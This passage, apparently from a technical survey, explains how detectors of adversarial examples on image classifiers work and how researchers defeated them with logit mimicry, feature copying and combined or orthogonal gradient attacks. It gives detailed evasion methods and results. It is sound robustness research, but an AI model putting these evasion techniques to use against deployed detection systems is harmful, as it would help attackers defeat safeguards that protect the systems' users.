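Malinin and Gales tested the detector mainly with an adaptive attack. It swapped the probabilities of the two most likely classes, then used a form of PGD to try to make the network output the swapped vector. The attack could change each colour value by up to 30 on the 0–255 scale, which is a large budget. They set the threshold so that the detector made both kinds of error equally often, which gives an error rate of 50% if the attack succeeds completely. On CIFAR-10, the other defences they tested reached 50%, including one that used ordinary adversarial training,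 while the Prior Network reached 25% after 1,000 attack steps. Its advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Attacks computed on a separately trained copy of the network failed entirely.

A Prior Network checks the overall level of the logits, which scores based on probabilities miss, as well as the differences between them. It does not check the hidden layers. The adaptive attack targeted only the probabilities and did not directly control α₀. Malinin and Gales also tried attacking the whole Dirichlet distribution, but found this harder to optimise and less effective.

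### Testing how the logits respond to noise

Roth and colleagues' detector adds random noise to an image and measures how the output moves, rather than where it lies. It relies on the adversarial cone, the tendency of noise to push an adversarial image's output back towards the original class.

Suppose that the network labels an image as class a, and the detector considers whether the image really belongs to class b. The log-odds of b against a are the difference between their logits:

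d_ab(x) = Z(x)_b − Z(x)_a

This is negative, because a has the largest logit. The detector adds random noise η to the image and records the change:

g_ab(x, η) = d_ab(x + η) − d_ab(x)

Noise makes the network slightly less certain even on normal images, and some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. The raw change therefore means different things for different pairs. For each pair, Roth and colleagues measured the average change μ_ab and its standard deviation σ_ab over normal training images of class a and many samples of noise. They used these to standardise the change, and averaged the result over the noise:

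ḡ_ab(x) = average over η of ( g_ab(x, η) − μ_ab ) / σ_ab

Each pair has its own threshold τ_ab, which makes 90 thresholds for ten classes. Roth and colleagues chose them to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives below a set limit. The detector flags the image if at least one class b passes its threshold:

max over b ≠ a of ( ḡ_ab(x) − τ_ab ) ≥ 0

An adversarial photograph of a truck might have a logit of 9 for "ship" and 4 for "truck", so the log-odds of truck against ship are −5. Adding noise changes the average logits to 7.5 and 5, which raises the log-odds to −2.5. If noise raises the same log-odds for real ships by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the photograph's standardised change is (2.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 4. A detector with a threshold of 2 would flag the image.

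The same numbers suggest what the image originally showed. The simplest rule for recovering the label picks the class that exceeds its threshold by the most:

G(x) = the class b with the largest ḡ_ab(x) − τ_ab

The value for the current label a is 0 by definition, so the label stays the same unless another class passes its threshold. In the example, "truck" exceeds its threshold by 2, and it becomes the new label if no other class exceeds its own threshold by more. Roth and colleagues got more accurate corrections by training a small classifier for each label a that uses all the standardised changes together. They trained these classifiers on PGD examples, whereas the formulas for detection and simple correction do not assume any particular attack.

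The detector uses several types and strengths of noise, with 256 samples of each, and takes a majority vote. The network has to process every noisy copy, so the computing time grows in proportion to the number of copies. Using only the best type of noise with fewer samples made the method about ten times faster, with no large loss of performance.

On CIFAR-10, the test detected 99.1% of PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 on a wide ResNet, a large image classifier, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Correction raised the network's accuracy on the attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7% and lowered its accuracy on normal images from 96.2% to 96.0%. On five networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the test detected at least 99.6% of attacks, with false positive rates of up to 1.9%.

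Roth and colleagues then designed an attack against their own defence. This version of PGD averages the loss over 100 noisy copies at each step, so that the wrong label persists when noise is added. On the wide ResNet, the detection rate fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, with a false positive rate of 4.5%, and accuracy after correction fell to 56.0%. Roth and colleagues had also raised the limit on false positives from 1% to 5%, so the drop in detection understates how much the attack weakened the detector.

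They tested a smaller, seven-layer network against a wider range of attacks:

| Attack on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network | False positive rate | Attacks detected | Accuracy on attacked images after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget | 0.8% | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| PGD, L2 budget | 1.0% | 96.1% | 92.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 4.8% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Defence-aware PGD | 2.8% | 75.5% | 56.6% |

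The test generalised well to attacks that Roth and colleagues had not used to train the correction step. Its performance fell most when the attacker targeted the property it measures. Roth and colleagues also tried attacks that sent gradients through the test itself, but attacks that averaged over noise worked better. Other researchers later found much stronger attacks.

The detector tests how the differences between logits respond to noise. It doesn't constrain the logits themselves, so an output that no normal image would produce can pass if its logit differences respond to noise as a normal output's would.

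### Testing a batch of images

All these detectors test one image at a time. Grosse and colleagues also tested whole batches by comparing pixel values directly, and found that 50 adversarial digits were enough to reliably distinguish fast gradient sign attacks from normal data. *USAD*, from June 2026, instead compares features from the last hidden layer to test whether a batch of recent queries has the same distribution as a reference set of clean images.

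Its first statistic, variance discrepancy, compares how widely the features spread. Let k(u, v) be a similarity measure that is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. The spread of a set S is:

V(S) = 1 − average of k(φ(s), φ(s′)) over all pairs of different images in S

The variance discrepancy is then:

VD = ( V(X) − V(Y) )²

If clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 and the queries an average of 0.3, their spreads are 0.4 and 0.7, and VD, the squared difference between the spreads, is 0.09. Because of the squaring, a batch that is too tightly clustered is as suspicious as one that is too spread out.

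The second statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures the response to noise. For each image, the detector adds several samples of noise and computes a covariance matrix Σₓ that records how much the features vary and which of them vary together. With ρ as a similarity measure for these matrices, it calculates:

PCD = average ρ within X + average ρ within Y − 2 × average ρ between X and Y

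This is close to 0 if clean images and queries respond to noise in the same way. The final score puts VD and PCD into a vector t and computes tᵀC⁻¹t, where C describes how the two statistics vary together on clean batches. Including C⁻¹ keeps the score from counting evidence shared by the two statistics twice.

To set the threshold, the detector mixes the queries with the reference images, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the score for each split. If the queries are clean, the score for the real split should be similar to the others. The detector raises an alarm when the real score is among the highest 5%, which limits the false alarm rate to 5% without any assumption about the attack. This limit holds only if the reference images are representative of clean queries, because a harmless change in the queries can also raise an alarm.

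The main test attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using PGD with a budget of 4/255. On batches of only ten images, all adversarial, USAD detected 100.0% of batches, compared with 75% for the best earlier batch test. An adaptive attacker, who increased the classifier's error while keeping USAD's score low, reduced detection to 81.8%. Against the same attacker, USAD detected 99.8% of batches when each contained 20 images.

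With batches of ten images, VD alone detected every batch attacked with ordinary PGD, while PCD alone detected only 49%. When the attacker targeted each statistic separately, detection fell to 19% for VD and 39% for PCD. Attackers could apparently restore a normal spread more easily than a normal response to noise, at least when they still had to fool the classifier.

USAD does not check the average position of the features, so neither of its statistics changes if the features of a whole batch shift together and keep the same spread and response to noise. An attacker can also hide a few adversarial images among normal ones. Even against ordinary PGD, USAD detected 90% of batches of 50 images when 20 were adversarial and 35% when ten were. VD alone detected 78% of the batches with ten, so combining it with the other statistic helps against an adaptive attacker but somewhat reduces sensitivity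 here. USAD can rank the images in a flagged batch by how much each contributed to the alarm, but its limit on false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole.

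## What happens when the attacker copies a normal output?

Any detector that flags outlier outputs has to accept the outputs of normal images. An attacker can therefore choose a normal image of the wrong class, record the network's output for it, and search for a small change to another image that produces nearly the same output. If the search succeeds, the altered image gets the wrong label and its output looks normal.

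### Copying the features of another image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced this kind of attack, the feature adversary. It uses two photographs. The attacker alters a source image x and copies the features of a guide image x_g from another class:

minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(x_g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The objective does not include a label, but if the features match, the label will too, because the final layer computes the logits from the features alone. A close match is usually enough. In the earlier example, the difference vector between "ship" and "truck" had a length of 1.5. If the copied features are 0.2 away from a real ship's, the lead of "ship" over "truck" can differ from the real ship's lead by at most 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3.

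Detectors can calculate the maximum softmax probability, the density score and the distance to the nearest class mean from the last hidden layer alone. Two images with identical features there get identical scores on all three, so an attacker who copies a normal image's features does not need to know which of these scores the defender uses.

Sabour and colleagues tested the attack mainly on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier with 4,096 features in its last hidden layer. They tried 100 random pairs of source and guide photographs, letting each colour value in the source change by up to 10 steps on the 0–255 scale. The altered image never kept the source's label, and it got the guide's label in 95% of cases. On five other networks, it got the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

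The altered image's features came close to the guide's but did not match them exactly. The remaining distance averaged 32% of the original distance between source and guide with a budget of 5 steps, 12% with 10 and 5% with 25. With a budget of 10 steps, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of the guide's class in 71% of the CaffeNet pairs.

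Sabour and colleagues also tested directly whether the altered image was an outlier. They fitted a local statistical model to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours in feature space, then checked how well it explained the altered image, the other five neighbours and ten images further away. The altered image fitted the model well. A second test, which compared directions to the neighbouring points, gave a similar result. Ordinary adversarial examples, made only to produce a wrong label, fitted much less well when tested against a model centred on their own nearest neighbour.

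These tests favour the attack somewhat, because the first model is centred on the guide and the attack moves the features towards that point. The altered image was often much closer to the guide than normal images of that class were to their nearest neighbours. A defender who had the guide image could treat such a near-duplicate as suspicious. The attacker can avoid this by using a private photograph as the guide.

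The linear argument for adversarial examples does not fully explain feature adversaries. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image, the search closed no more than about 20% of the gap to the guide. The search on the full network could close at least half of the gap, even in most of the earlier layers they tried. It also worked about as well on a version of CaffeNet with random weights, which suggests that the network's structure matters as well as its training.

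On low-resolution images and handwritten characters, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. Copying the last hidden layer often failed on a version of CaffeNet retrained to recognise photographic styles, although copying its class scores worked.

### Copying the logits

Logit matching applies the same idea one layer later. The attacker picks a normal image x_t from the target class and solves:

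minimise ‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Matching the logits instead of the features gives the attacker fewer numbers to match. The small CIFAR-10 network described earlier has 256 features but only ten logits. But many different feature vectors produce the same logits, so a detector that reads the features may still find something unusual.

Suppose that a network distinguishes cats, dogs and trucks. When it labels a normal photograph "dog", the three logits average (2, 8, 1), and each varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1.5. A detector measures the distance from this average in standard deviations:

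distance = ‖Z(x) − (2, 8, 1)‖ / 1.5

If the logits follow a normal distribution, 99% of normal dog outputs have a distance below 3.37. The defender uses this as the threshold and accepts a false positive rate of 1%.

An attacker now alters a photograph of a cat. One attack makes the lead of "dog" as large as possible, while another tries to match the average logits of normal dogs:

| Attack | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Distance | Result |
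|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the lead of "dog" | (−5, 20, −4) | 9.8 | Flagged |
| Match the average logits | (2.1, 7.8, 1.1) | 0.16 | Accepted |

The network labels both images "dog" with a probability above 0.99. The first attack fails because it keeps increasing a lead that was already large enough.

The second attack's output is unusually close to the average. The output for a typical dog photograph is about 1.6 standard deviations away, and only about one in 900 is as close as 0.16. A defender could therefore also reject outputs that are too close to the average. To pass this check, the attacker can instead copy the output for one particular dog photograph. For example, one photograph has logits of (3.2, 6.9, 2.0), which are an unremarkable 1.3 standard deviations from the average.

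In *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) found a similar difference between extreme and normal targets on ImageNet. They attacked a GoogLeNet network that used OpenMax in place of the softmax. OpenMax compares an image's logits with the average logits of each class and can label the image "unknown". They tried to move each of eight ordinary photographs and four unrecognisable images into every other class.

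The first attack aimed for a logit of 100 for the target class and −100 for every other class. It succeeded for 64.5% to 91.0% of the target classes, depending on the image. The second attack aimed for the target class's average logits instead and succeeded for 94.7% to 100%. With an ordinary softmax, which does not check whether the logits are normal, both attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time.

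The search stopped as soon as OpenMax assigned the target label, so the final logits did not have to be close to the average. OpenMax recognised one photograph as a stingray with 92% probability, but gave the altered version only a 29% probability of being a goldfish. Requiring a minimum probability would catch some of these attacks. It would also reject some normal images, since OpenMax gave one correctly labelled photograph of a bee a probability of only 16%.

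### Two defeats of the log-odds test

The log-odds test measures how the differences between logits change when the detector adds noise to an image. Two teams independently defeated it by making adversarial images whose logits match those of normal images.

Tramèr and colleagues began by working out why earlier attacks had failed. Let a be the label that the network assigned, b another class and η the noise. Before standardisation, the test's statistic is the sum of two parts:

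s₁ = average over η of ( Z(x + η)_b − Z(x + η)_a )

s₂ = Z(x)_a − Z(x)_b

The first part measures sensitivity to noise and is large if noise tends to make the network prefer b. The second measures confidence and is large if the network strongly prefers a on the image without noise. An attacker has to keep the sum small to pass.

In the earlier example, the adversarial photograph had a logit of 9 for "ship" and 4 for "truck", and noise changed these to 7.5 and 5 on average. That makes s₂ = 5 and s₁ = −2.5, for a sum of 2.5. Real ships had an average sum of 0.5.

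Standard attacks fail in different ways:

- PGD makes s₂ abnormally large. Suppose that it gives "ship" a lead of 20, which noise reduces to 14. The label is very stable, but the sum is 20 − 14 = 6.
- A Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 stops close to the decision boundary, so s₂ is almost 0. But noise easily changes the label. If "truck" leads by an average of 2 after adding noise, s₁ and the sum are both about 2.

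This also explains why the defence-aware attack that Roth and colleagues tried did not defeat the test: it still rewarded excessive confidence.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the same type of network on CIFAR-10, using the defenders' code and a budget of 8/255. They first matched the logits of a normal image from another class, which gave s₂ an ordinary size. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the test detected 17% of the attacks with one source of noise and 10% with ten. The test may have done worse with ten sources because combining ten tests without raising the overall false positive rate requires making each one less strict.

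The remaining detections were possible because the test runs the network again on noisy copies of the image. Matching the original logits does not guarantee that the logits of the noisy copies will match too. Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the matching objective over noise:

minimise the average over η of ‖Z(x′ + η) − Z(x_t)‖²

This attack still fooled the classifier every time, and the detection rate fell to 0%. Roth and colleagues had also averaged over noise, but that was not enough because they averaged a different objective.

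Hosseini and colleagues copied class averages instead of a single image. For each class t, they computed the average logits h_t of normal images and the average logits h′_t of the same images with noise. Their logit mimicry attack minimises:

0.25 · ‖Z(x′) − h_t‖ + 0.75 · ‖Z(x′ + η) − h′_t‖

They also tested the attack against a stronger detector that they built, a small neural network whose inputs are an image's ten logits and the ten average logits of its noisy copies. It can learn many kinds of patterns in these 20 numbers, whereas the log-odds test detects only a shift towards another class.

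The experiments used ResNet-56, an image classifier with an accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10. Hosseini and colleagues tested 1,000 images with a budget of 8/255 and four strengths of noise. The table gives the range of detection rates across those strengths, at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Attack | Log-odds test | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, κ = 50 | 55.4–99.9% | 99.0–100% |
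| The same attack, averaged over noise | 48.8–88.2% | 81.6–99.6% |
| Logit mimicry | 0.0–2.2% | 0.0–1.6% |

Both detectors flagged mimicry attacks less often than they flagged normal images, probably because the attack targets the middle of the normal range, while real images are spread across it. A detector that guessed at random would have caught 5% of the attacks.

That closeness to the average may also have made the attack detectable by a detector trained on such attacks. When Hosseini and colleagues retrained their detector on mimicry attacks, it caught 62.7% of new ones. They then changed the attack so that it also lowered the detector's estimate of how likely the input was to be an attack, and detection fell to 1.7%.

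Finally, in each of 25 rounds, they generated 1,000 attacks against the current detector and retrained it on those attacks and 1,000 normal images. The final detector caught 83.1% of ordinary mimicry attacks but only 2.9% of attacks designed to evade it. Retraining had helped the detector recognise earlier attacks but had not made it much harder to generate new ones that evaded it.

### Copying the input to a generative classifier

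Copying also works against much more complicated systems, if the attacker can find a point that all the information passes through. In 2019, Li and colleagues proposed a generative classifier. For each possible class, it encodes the image as if it belonged to that class, draws ten random codes, and reconstructs both the image and the label from each. Four terms, including the two reconstruction errors, determine the class's logit. A detector then rejects the image if the classifier's probabilities diverge too far from the average for the assigned class.

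Standard attacks had performed poorly against this system. Even with perturbations of up to 25/255 on CIFAR-10, they did not reduce the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms and found that only the label reconstruction error differed much between classes. Attacking this term alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack was not designed to evade the detector, but the detector still caught only 20% of the attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

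The researchers first tried to fool the detector as well by minimising its divergence score directly, but this required a lot of computation and did not work. They then matched the attacked image's reconstructed label scores to those of a normal image from another class. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, this fooled the classifier and the detector at the same time in 99% of cases.

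An even simpler attack succeeded every time. The CIFAR-10 version of the classifier takes its input from an intermediate layer of VGG, a pretrained image network, rather than directly from pixels. Tramèr and colleagues altered an image so that its features at that layer closely matched those of a normal image from another class. The encoder, the reconstructions and the detector then all worked from almost the same values as they would for the normal image, so the attacker did not have to target them separately.

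On MNIST, where the classifier reads the pixels directly, an attack that matched label scores produced images that each succeeded 90% of the time. The classifier's random codes also caused it to mislabel about 10% of unaltered images. Tramèr and colleagues therefore fixed the random draws and used a different attack, which increased the error for the true class and stopped once the detector accepted the image. This second attack succeeded every time, which suggests that the randomness, rather than resistance to the attack, had caused the earlier failures.

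### What a copied layer leaves exposed

Matching one layer makes all later layers match, but earlier layers can still differ. Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the values at different layers of CaffeNet. Reconstructions from early layers looked more like the source, while those from late layers looked more like the guide.

Early layers are also harder to copy, because the pixels can hardly change. With a budget of 10 steps, copying CaffeNet's second convolutional layer left 66% of the original distance to the guide, compared with 12% for the last hidden layer. Even with 25 steps, 45% of the distance remained.

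*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes a detector that compares an image's values at every layer with those of the training images. To attack it, the researchers altered each image to copy another image's first-layer values, so that the later layers would match too. They copied the image from a different class that was already closest at the first layer.

The experiments allowed large changes, up to 0.3 for handwritten digits and 0.1 for photographs of house numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the altered images became ambiguous. If a person can no longer tell which digit an image shows, it is unclear whether the network's new label is a mistake. Requiring an attacker to copy the outputs of early layers may therefore force visible changes, at least on these simple images.

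*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) presents a detector that looks for inconsistencies between layers and combines two scores. Each score was generally weakest against an attack that targeted it directly. Combining them helped because some attacks that looked normal on one score still looked abnormal on the other.

An attacker can also avoid unusual values by keeping the hidden layers close to those of the original image, without copying another class. In *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, Xu, Tao and Zhang (2022) set a separate limit for every neuron in a chosen layer. A single fixed limit worked badly because a change of 1 might be large for one neuron and trivial for another, so they limited how far each value could move within that neuron's distribution over the training images.

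Suppose the limit is 10 percentile points. A neuron at its 60th percentile can then move anywhere between its 50th and 70th. If its values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this range is 0 to about 0.52. A neuron at its 95th percentile must stay above its 85th, which is about 1.04, but has no upper limit. The attack adds a penalty that grows as a neuron approaches the edge of its range.

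Xu and colleagues compared this attack with the basic iterative method on ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, with both attacks producing about the same confidence in the wrong label. In the three layers they measured, the neuron that moved furthest shifted by 24 to 35 percentile points under their attack and by 62 to 90 under the basic iterative method. They also tested three detectors, which their attack evaded about as well as other attacks did, or better.

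The attack gains this control by allowing larger changes to individual pixels. Against an adversarially trained ResNet152, one version removed the correct label from the network's top five answers in 97% of cases, compared with 58% for the basic iterative method. But its largest pixel change was about 22% of the full scale, compared with 4% for the basic method. People given five seconds to pick the real image from a pair chose the altered one only 36% of the time, so they could often tell the difference.

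An attack can keep each neuron within its own range and still produce an abnormal combination of values. If two neurons usually rise together, for example, an attack could raise one and lower the other without breaking either limit. A Mahalanobis detector could detect this because it measures how features vary together. The neurons that Xu and colleagues limited could also belong to a separate reference network, in which case the attacked network's own features had no direct limit.

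### Do all logit statistics fail?

Hosseini and colleagues concluded that "statistics of logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples". Their experiments are too narrow to prove this, because they used one network, one dataset of small photographs, and detectors with two hidden layers of 100 values each. A larger detector trained on many more attacks might have done better.

A more general argument also supports their conclusion. Their trained detector receives 20 numbers for each image. If an altered image produces the same 20 numbers as a normal one, no detector using only those numbers can tell them apart, however large it is. The attacker can adjust 3,072 pixel values to match them. For ImageNet, the equivalent detector would receive 2,000 numbers, and the attacker could adjust the 150,528 values in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

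Even if an image has more pixel values than the attacker has numbers to match, the attacker may not be able to match them within the perturbation budget, so this has to be tested on each network. The attacker also needs to vary the target outputs. If every attack copies the same average, each output may look normal on its own, but together they cluster more tightly than normal outputs do.

Hosseini and colleagues also argue that these detectors rely on properties that a network does not need in order to classify well. Ordinary training rewards correct labels but does not require the logits of every misclassified image to shift in a recognisable way under noise, so an attacker can remove the shift and keep the wrong label. This is a good reason to distrust other statistics that happen to separate today's attacks from normal images, but it does not rule out detectors based on a property that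 the network does need.

Results on other systems partly support the broader claim. Tramèr and colleagues reduced detection to 0% on a different network, although they also used CIFAR-10. Sabour and colleagues closely matched thousands of features on ImageNet, but they used networks from 2012 to 2014 and did not test the response to noise.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) extends the evidence to detectors that measure distances between features. Two of these detectors used the same layer, one with a single covariance matrix for all classes and the other with a separate matrix for each class. An attack that lowered the first detector's score also reduced the second's detection rate to 0%. Targeting two layers together defeated all the detectors of this type tested on either layer. One detector had appeared to resist by flagging every attack, but it also flagged 77% of new normal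 images. The attacks were a newly defined kind, so the figures may not apply directly to attacks with a small pixel budget.

There is therefore a strong case against using logit statistics to detect attacks on networks with ordinary training. Adversarially trained networks may be an exception. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) found that these networks' features retain enough information to approximately reconstruct the image, which makes it harder to copy another class's output without visibly changing the image.

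## How does an attacker fool the classifier and the detector together?

An attacker who knows how the detector calculates its score can search for an altered image that gets both the wrong label and an acceptable score. The attacker does not need to copy a normal output, because any output that meets both conditions is enough.

Let g(x′) be the detector's score minus its threshold, so that the detector accepts the image when g(x′) is below 0. To pass off a truck as a ship, the attacker needs an image x′ that meets three conditions:

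- The change is within the budget: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
- The classifier labels x′ "ship".
- The detector accepts x′: g(x′) < 0.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* why having to get past the detector makes the search harder. Without a detector, PGD's projection keeps the image within the budget, so every gradient step can be used to change the label. The detector's score is another complicated function of the pixels, and no simple projection returns an image to an acceptable score. The gradient steps therefore have to work on both the label and the score, and a step that helps with one may undo progress on the other.

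### Why adding the two losses often fails

The usual approach is to minimise a weighted sum:

L(x′, t) + λ · g(x′)

The weight λ sets how much the detector counts relative to the classifier. But the image with the lowest sum does not necessarily meet both conditions. Suppose that the search can reach three images, and that L is simply the lead of "truck" over "ship", which has to become negative:

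| Image | Lead of "truck" | Detector's g | Sum, λ = 0.1 | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −8 | 1.2 | −6 | −78 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1.1 | −2 | −11 |
| C | −9 | 4 | −8.6 | −5 | 31 |

Only image B fools both the classifier and the detector, but no weight λ gives it the lowest sum. B's sum is lower than A's only if λ is below 0.43, and lower than C's only if λ is above 1.6. C has the lowest sum if λ is 0.1, and A has the lowest if λ is 1 or 10.

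Bryniarski and colleagues call this problem "perturbation waste". The attack on image A uses its perturbation budget to improve a detector score that was already good enough, while the classifier still labels the image correctly. Even when a suitable weight exists, the attacker does not know it in advance, and a weight that works at the start of the search may be wrong near the end. If one gradient is much larger than the other, the larger one also determines almost every step.

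A simple remedy is to give no credit for exceeding what a condition requires. If negative values count as 0, the sums for A, B and C with λ = 1 become 2, 0 and 4, so the search ranks B first.

Tramèr and colleagues found similar waste in the published test of a defence that has a separate detector for each class. Once the classifier assigns a label, only that label's detector checks the image, and it accepts the image if its score is high enough. The defenders' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, even if the defence would not use that detector. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, and once the classifier had assigned that label, they raised only that class's detector score. At a false positive rate of 5%, their attack reduced the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11%. The detectors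 had gone through adversarial training, which may explain why some robustness remained.

### Treating "adversarial" as an extra class

Carlini and Wagner avoided the weighted sum by combining the classifier and the detector into one function. Let Z_F be the logits of a classifier with N classes, and Z_D the output of a detector that flags an image when Z_D is positive. The combined function G has N + 1 outputs:

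G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)_N+1 = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

The extra output stands for "adversarial". If the largest logit is 9, for "ship", and Z_D is 0.5, the extra output is 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, so "adversarial" wins. If Z_D falls to −0.5, the extra output is 4.5 and "ship" wins. As long as the largest logit is positive, "ship" can win only if its logit is the largest and the detector accepts the image.

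Carlini and Wagner then ran their usual attack on G as if it were an ordinary network. The attack compares the value of the target class, "ship", with the highest value among the other classes. When that highest value belongs to "truck", the search works on fooling the classifier, and when it belongs to "adversarial", the search works on fooling the detector. Once "ship" has the highest value of all, the search can concentrate on reducing the distortion. They also designed G to be mostly linear, so that its values would not vary by several orders of magnitude and one constant c could work throughout the search.

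Carlini and Wagner used this method against two detectors that are themselves neural networks. Gong and colleagues' detector takes the image as input, and it caught 98% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST that targeted only the classifier. When the attack targeted the classifier and detector together, it succeeded every time. Metzen and colleagues' detector takes values from inside a CIFAR-10 classifier as input, and the same attack defeated it completely.

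An attacker needs no new function to fool the network that Grosse and colleagues trained with an extra class, because that class is already one of the network's outputs. The ordinary attack on the retrained network succeeded in every case. The attacker didn't need the defender's exact network either. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies on different halves of the data and attacked one to fool the other. This worked 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defence, and increased the average distortion by only 4%.

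### Choosing an objective that gradients can follow

The density score, which compares an image's features with those of training images, required a different objective. With f as the Carlini-Wagner loss and K(x′) as the density score, Carlini and Wagner solved:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ( f(x′) + max{ −log K(x′) − m, 0 } )

Here m is the median of −log K over the training images. The last term falls to 0 once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images, so the search does not distort the image further just to raise its density.

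The attack first ignores the detector and finds an ordinary adversarial example, then uses that image as the starting point for the full problem. Each of these two stages can use a different value of c. To save time, Carlini and Wagner initially estimated the density from 100 random training images instead of the whole set.

This produced undetected adversarial examples on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the score failed even against attacks not designed to evade it. Keeping the defender's data secret did not help, because an attacker with a separate 5% of the training data succeeded with the same distortion.

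The dropout test, which measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are switched off, was harder to evade. It caught 75% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner first tried the extra-class method again, using the uncertainty U and its threshold τ:

G(x)_N+1 = (1 + U(x) − τ) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

This function correctly describes what the attacker wants, but the test still caught 60% of the resulting attacks because U depends on probabilities rather than logits, so no single value of c worked throughout the search. The original Carlini-Wagner experiments with probabilities had the same problem.

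Carlini and Wagner therefore removed U from the objective. Uncertainty is low whenever all the runs agree, so the attacker only needs to make them agree on the wrong label. They fixed several random dropout patterns, treated the network under each pattern as an ordinary network, and minimised the average Carlini-Wagner loss over them. The new attack fooled the defence 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the test would have appeared to catch most attacks by an opponent who knew everything about it.

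### Working on one condition at a time

These attacks required a new objective for almost every kind of detector. Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two general rules that need only the gradients of the classifier's loss and the detector's score. One of them, selective gradient descent, checks the label before each step. If the image does not have the target label, the step lowers the classifier's loss. Otherwise, it lowers the detector's score. Because each step targets only one of the two, there is no weight to tune between them.

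A step that lowers the detector's score can restore the correct label, so the next step has to change the label again. If the gradients for the classifier and the detector point in nearly opposite directions, each step may keep undoing the one before.

Orthogonal projected gradient descent tries to prevent this. Let a be the gradient of the condition that the search is working on and b the gradient of the other. The attack removes the part of a that lies along b:

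a⊥ = a − ( (a · b) / ‖b‖² ) b

The result is at right angles to b, so a small enough step along it leaves the other condition almost unchanged.

An image with only two pixel values shows how this works. Suppose that the classifier's loss has the gradient a = (3, 1) and the detector's score has the gradient b = (−2, 1). Both need to fall. Moving against a by 0.01 times its length lowers the loss by about 0.10 but raises the detector's score by 0.05. Since a · b = −5 and ‖b‖² = 5, the corrected direction is:

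a⊥ = (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2)

Moving against (1, 2) by the same factor lowers the loss by 0.05 and leaves the detector's score unchanged. The loss falls half as fast, but the next step does not have to undo a change in the detector's score. If a and b pointed in exactly opposite directions, a⊥ would be zero and the attack could not move. This is unlikely with thousands of pixel values, but nearly opposite directions can still slow the attack.

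Bryniarski and colleagues tested both rules on four published detectors:

- The Honeypot defence trains the network to contain deliberate weaknesses that attacks are likely to exploit, and flags images whose hidden values resemble the known pattern for one of them.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognise attacks from hidden-layer values.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which processes a transformed version of the image.
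- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels, so it checks the input instead of the output.

Each attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, and the detectors had a false positive rate of 5%. The table compares the results with the success rates of earlier attacks:

| Detector | Earlier attacks, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 8/255 |
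|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | not tested | 100% |

With the larger budget, the orthogonal attack still succeeded 62% to 98% of the time when the detectors rejected half of all normal images. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the steganalysis detector's original classifier with a small neural network, so their result for that detector applies more to its pixel statistics than to the exact published system.

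Against Dense Layer Analysis with the small budget, however, the orthogonal rule succeeded less than half as often as the selective rule, possibly because removing the component along one gradient left too little of the other. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack without considering how a particular defence works.

Detector papers now commonly include attacks on both the classifier and the detector. In *GraphRectify* (2026), all four attacks in the final evaluation are designed to fool both together. *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for models that combine images and text, is tested against selective gradient descent, among other attacks. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that a detector may appear effective against attacks on the classifier alone and then fail when the attacker's objective includes the detector's score. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts*, used alone,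 kept a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% against an attack on both, at a false positive rate of 5%.

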